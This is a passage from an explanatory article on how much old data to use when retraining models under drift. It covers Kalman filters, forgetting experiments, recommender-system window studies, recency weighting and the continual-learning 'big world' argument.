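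Rare events are a problem for any window. If droughts occur at random, once every five years on average, a twelve-month window has a 1 − e^(−1/5) = 18 percent chance of including the start of one. Ten years of data would include two on average, which is still very little to learn from. Prices from other regions that have had droughts might help the electricity company more than a longer history of its own.

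### The best window for a drifting quantity

A simple model shows how drift limits the useful length of a window. Suppose the true value of some quantity changes every day by a random step with variance q. The company sees only a noisy observation each day, with noise variance σ², and estimates today's value by averaging the last N observations. The estimate has two sources of error:

1. Averaging reduces the noise variance to σ²/N.
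2. Older observations miss the latest changes. Today's step is missing from N − 1 of the N observations, yesterday's from N − 2, and so on. The resulting error is q[(N − 1)² + (N − 2)² + … + 1²]/N², which simplifies to q(N − 1)(2N − 1)/(6N).

The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

σ²/N + q(N − 1)(2N − 1)/(6N)

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when N is close to √(3σ²/q), so the best window is longer when the quantity is noisier and shorter when it changes faster. The table uses σ² = 300 and q = 1.

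| Window (days) | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 19.5 | 24.5 |
| 365 | 0.8 | 121.2 | 122.0 |

The best window is 30 days. Halving or doubling it raises the error by about a quarter, but using a full year of data makes the error six times as large.

A running estimate does better. Each day, the company moves its estimate m part of the way towards the new observation y:

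m ← m + K(y − m)

The best K depends on how uncertain the estimate already is. If the estimate's error variance is P, a day's drift raises it to P + q, and the best K is (P + q)/(P + q + σ²). The new observation then reduces the variance to (1 − K)(P + q). After many days, K settles at 0.056 and P at 16.8, 14 percent below the best window's 19.5. This method, called a Kalman filter, takes the same few operations every day, however long the history.

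Most of this improvement comes from weighting recent observations more heavily, and old ones contribute little. An observation's influence halves every 12 days, and observations more than 90 days old together have less than 1 percent of the total weight. If the company recalculated the same weighted average from scratch every day, using only the last 90 observations, the error would still be 16.8.

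In this model, infrequent replacement adds more error than the window does. Freezing an estimate for k days adds kq to its error. Over a 30-day replacement period, this averages 14.5, which raises the best window's error from 19.5 to 34.0. The extra error doesn't depend on N, so a company can choose the window and the replacement period separately.

In this model, the quantity has no tendency to return to an earlier level, so once you know today's value, past values don't help you predict future ones. Old data would be worth more in a market with recurring patterns.

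### Why neural networks can't do the same

A Kalman filter works because two numbers, the estimate and its error variance, summarize everything past observations reveal about the quantity being estimated. Neural networks have no summary this short. The best value of each weight depends on the others, so engineers would have to track the uncertainty about every pair of weights, which takes about half a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights. Even then, the update would be only approximate, because a network's output isn't a weighted sum of its inputs.

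Ordinary training keeps no record of how strongly older examples support each weight, which is why it can cause forgetting.

Limited storage creates a similar problem even when tracking a single drifting number. Kumar's group analysed a learner that can store only a rough version of its running estimate. Over most of the range they examined, larger update steps made it lose more old information, while smaller steps made it take in too little new information. The best step was smaller when the number changed slowly.

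### Learning the same task again

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much forgetting hurts performance when some tasks return. Their networks classified handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled and the labels shuffled, so the correct answer for a picture of a 3 might be "5". Every second task used the same scrambling and labels, while each task in between used new ones that never came back.

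At each step, a network received 16 images and adjusted its weights once, using those images and 16 stored ones. Its score was its average accuracy on new images over the whole sequence, so staying accurate on an earlier task raised the score only if that task returned.

In the first comparison, one network could store a million examples and another only 1,000. The network with less storage quickly forgot a task that occurred once, but the two networks had similar average accuracy.

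The second comparison is closer to periodic retraining. One network went back to random weights and emptied its store after each task, while the other kept its weights and its store. Resetting clearly reduced accuracy when each task lasted 2,000 steps, but made only a slight difference when each lasted 20,000, because relearning took up a small part of the longer task. If relearning takes 500 steps and halves the network's correct answers during that time, the network loses 12.5 percent of its correct answers over a 2,000-step task, but only 1.25 percent over a 20,000-step one.

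The researchers then repeated the long tasks with smaller networks, reducing each hidden layer from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10. As the networks shrank, resetting began to give better results. With 10 units per layer, the network that was never reset became less accurate over time because it lacked the capacity to retain old tasks and learn new ones.

The experiment favours resetting because the resets came exactly when the task changed. A company that retrains by the calendar wouldn't have that timing, as in Dasari's simulations of recurring drift. But the experiment also puts resetting at a disadvantage, because the reset network had to make predictions as it relearned, while the electricity company's new network trains on a full year of stored data before anyone uses it.

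The scrambled tasks also had almost nothing in common. The researchers designed them that way to isolate the effect of memory, so the experiment can't show whether a network builds up general skills over many related tasks.

### When dropping old data helps

Recommendation systems provide some of the clearest evidence that old data can do harm. In *Are We Forgetting Something?*, Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022) treated the maximum age of the training data as a setting to tune, like a learning rate. They tested seven recommendation methods on two news and three retail datasets, though they couldn't run every method on every dataset.

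The next table compares two versions of a method that recommends items with similar audiences. Both give more weight to a user's recent views when making a recommendation. One weights all training data equally when learning the similarities, and the other gives recent data more weight. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the item the user viewed next is nearer the top of the list.

| Dataset | Equal weights, all data | Equal weights, best window | Recent data weighted more, all data |
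|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (news) | 0.60 | 6.44 (5 hours) | 3.92 |
| NEWS | 1.49 | 5.76 (2 hours) | 2.60 |
| Yoochoose (retail) | 17.10 | 18.52 (9 days) | 18.84 |
| RETAIL | 8.50 | 8.51 (22 days) | 8.81 |
| CosmeticsShop (retail) | 6.44 | 6.43 (95 days) | 6.41 |

On news data, a window of a few hours was far better than the full week. On two of the retail datasets, the length of the window made almost no difference to the score, though a shorter window can still save computation. With another method on the Yoochoose data, the best window improved the score from 19.04 to 20.69 and cut the running time from 953 seconds to 94.

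Weighting recent data more heavily was slightly better than a short window on two retail datasets but much worse on news. This may be because the method's similarity measure ignores the overall size of the weights. If every view of two old articles has a weight of 0.01, the articles still look just as similar, so the system can keep recommending them.

Verachtert and colleagues confirmed the benefit in live tests on two news sites, using simple lists of popular articles. On the first, shortening the window from three hours to one raised the click rate by 7 percent over three days. On the second, a two-hour window beat windows of six and ten hours by 7 to 8 percent over two weeks. These are good tests, but a list of what is popular now is unusually dependent on recent data.

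More complex models may need more history. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) compares a neural network with a simpler method that finds similar browsing sessions. Both did worse when trained on shorter windows of data, but the network's results fell more. It found 5.7 percent more of the relevant items in its top five suggestions than the simpler method when both were trained on all the data, but 29.6 percent fewer when both were trained on only the last 14 days.

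A shorter window makes the training data more recent but also reduces the amount. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that larger training samples usually improved recommendations across 11 datasets, with samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions. A service with many users can use a shorter window because even a week gives it plenty of data, while a small shop may have to include older data to get enough.

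Outside recommendation, the trade-off can look much like the one in the simple drift model. *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009) predicts which internet addresses will attack a network. Its predictions improved as the training window grew to five or six days and got worse with longer windows. Over a ten-day test, making new predictions daily also caught many more attackers than keeping the original ones.

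### How fast data loses its value

Data loses value at different rates in different subjects. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, found that the rate varied between topics on the discussion site Reddit, and that world news lost value quickly. Similarly, when Li's group trained language models, old web pages helped with mathematics but hurt with newer programming tools.

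General text keeps its value for years. For predicting the next word, 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text can be worth about as much as 50 megabytes of current text. If data arrives steadily and loses half its value every h years, a window of N years contains this share of the value of an endless history:

1 − 2^(−N/h)

A twelve-month window holds only 9 percent of the total value if the half-life is seven years, but more than 99.9 percent if it is one month. Keeping older data will improve the model's accuracy less than the 9 percent figure suggests, because each extra batch of data usually improves a model less than the one before. The formula also assumes that old data only becomes less useful, but the news results show that it can make a model worse.

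In some factories, the age of a training image is a poor guide to its value. *InCLAD* (2026) describes inspection systems that must learn to find defects in new components as a factory introduces them. Suppose a factory photographs each component for training only when production begins. A twelve-month window would then drop the images of every component introduced more than a year ago, including those the factory still makes. The factory should instead train on images of every component still in production.

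That requires the factory to have kept the images. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* says that manufacturers often can't store historical data for retraining because of its volume, rules on data use or system limits. A factory in that position has a much stronger reason to keep old weights than a company that can easily store its data, because it can't train a new model on images it no longer has.

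### Using old data without keeping old weights

A company that does have the data can use more of it and still start from random weights. One option is recency weighting, which multiplies each example's error during training by a factor such as

2^(−age/h)

With h set to one year, a year-old example counts half as much as a new one, and a five-year-old example about 3 percent as much. This weighting reduces the harm from drift, but the company still has to process all its past data at every retraining.

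The company can avoid that by sampling, with the same factor as the probability of including each example. Each run then contains half the examples from a year ago and 3 percent of those from five years ago. However long the history, the expected amount of data is at most h/ln 2, or 17.3 months' worth when h is one year. Each run would therefore take about 44 percent more computation than a run on the twelve-month window. Random sampling will miss many rare events, but the company can include all the data from droughts and harsh winters.

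It can also supply old facts as inputs. The electricity company could train on twelve months of examples but give the network the prices from the same week in each of the previous five years. The network would then have some long-term information for every forecast, but it still couldn't learn how prices respond to a drought if none of its training examples came from one.

Large recommenders already use long user histories in this way. OneTrans, the ByteDance model (Zhang et al.), reduces computation by updating only the most recent events in each layer, though those events can still draw on the full history. It also computes the user's side once and reuses it for every item it considers. In a live test, OneTrans raised sales per user by 5.68 percent, but that figure covers the whole design, so the share that came from longer histories is unknown.

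Another method trains on older parts of each user's history without making the input longer. *Sliding Window Training* (2024) describes a recommender that trains on different stretches of a user's history in different passes through the data. It did better on every measure than a model trained only on the most recent stretch.

*Is Sliding Window All You Need?* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2026) repeated the experiment on public data. On one set of shopping records, the sliding-window method found 6.34 percent more of the relevant items, but training took five times as long. Moving the window two events at a time kept most of the improvement and cut the training time by about a third. A second dataset, with ten times as many products, was too large for the researchers' equipment and gave disappointing results.

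Some of that improvement may have come from extra training, because the comparison model made the same number of passes but trained for only a fifth of the time. The reported average history on the first dataset is also only 18 events, and the default window is 100, so most users probably had no older events beyond the window for the method to use.

### The "big world" argument

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that AI systems should never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any learner or simulator, so every model is an approximation that needs constant updating. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually.

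Kumar and colleagues explain a similar idea with electricity prices. Suppose prices follow one fixed pattern in summer and another in winter. A large enough network could learn both and then stop training, but a network with room for only one would have to relearn each pattern when its season arrived. Constant learning can therefore help even if the patterns never change, as long as nearby days resemble each other.

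This is a good argument against freezing a small network for a long time. It may also be an argument against a twelve-month window, which makes the small network fit both seasons at once when it needs only the current one. But it is a weak argument for keeping old knowledge, since the small network does best by discarding what it learned about winter when summer comes. It also matters less when a company can afford a network large enough for its problem, as an electricity forecaster probably can.

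There is little direct evidence yet for the stronger claim that some skills emerge only after years of continuous training. Taobao's older recommender did better after several years of daily updates than when trained from scratch, but it had probably also learned from much more data. A fair test would compare a continuously updated model with a new one given the same history and the same amount of computation.

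The experiment by Li's group came fairly close to such a test. Their best updated language model scored slightly lower on general tests than a new one trained on half as many tokens, so updates covering eleven years of web pages gave it no visible advantage in general skill. Language models also learn complicated skills in a single training run of weeks or months, from text that people wrote over decades. For these models at least, it seems to matter more that the data covers a long period than that the training does.

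Systems that create their own training data by acting could be different. A robot that learns to open doors can then practise in the rooms behind them, which may lead to further skills. Its owner could store this experience and train a new network on it, but only because an earlier network had learned enough to collect it. Even then, the owner would need the old network only until the new one had learned to open doors.
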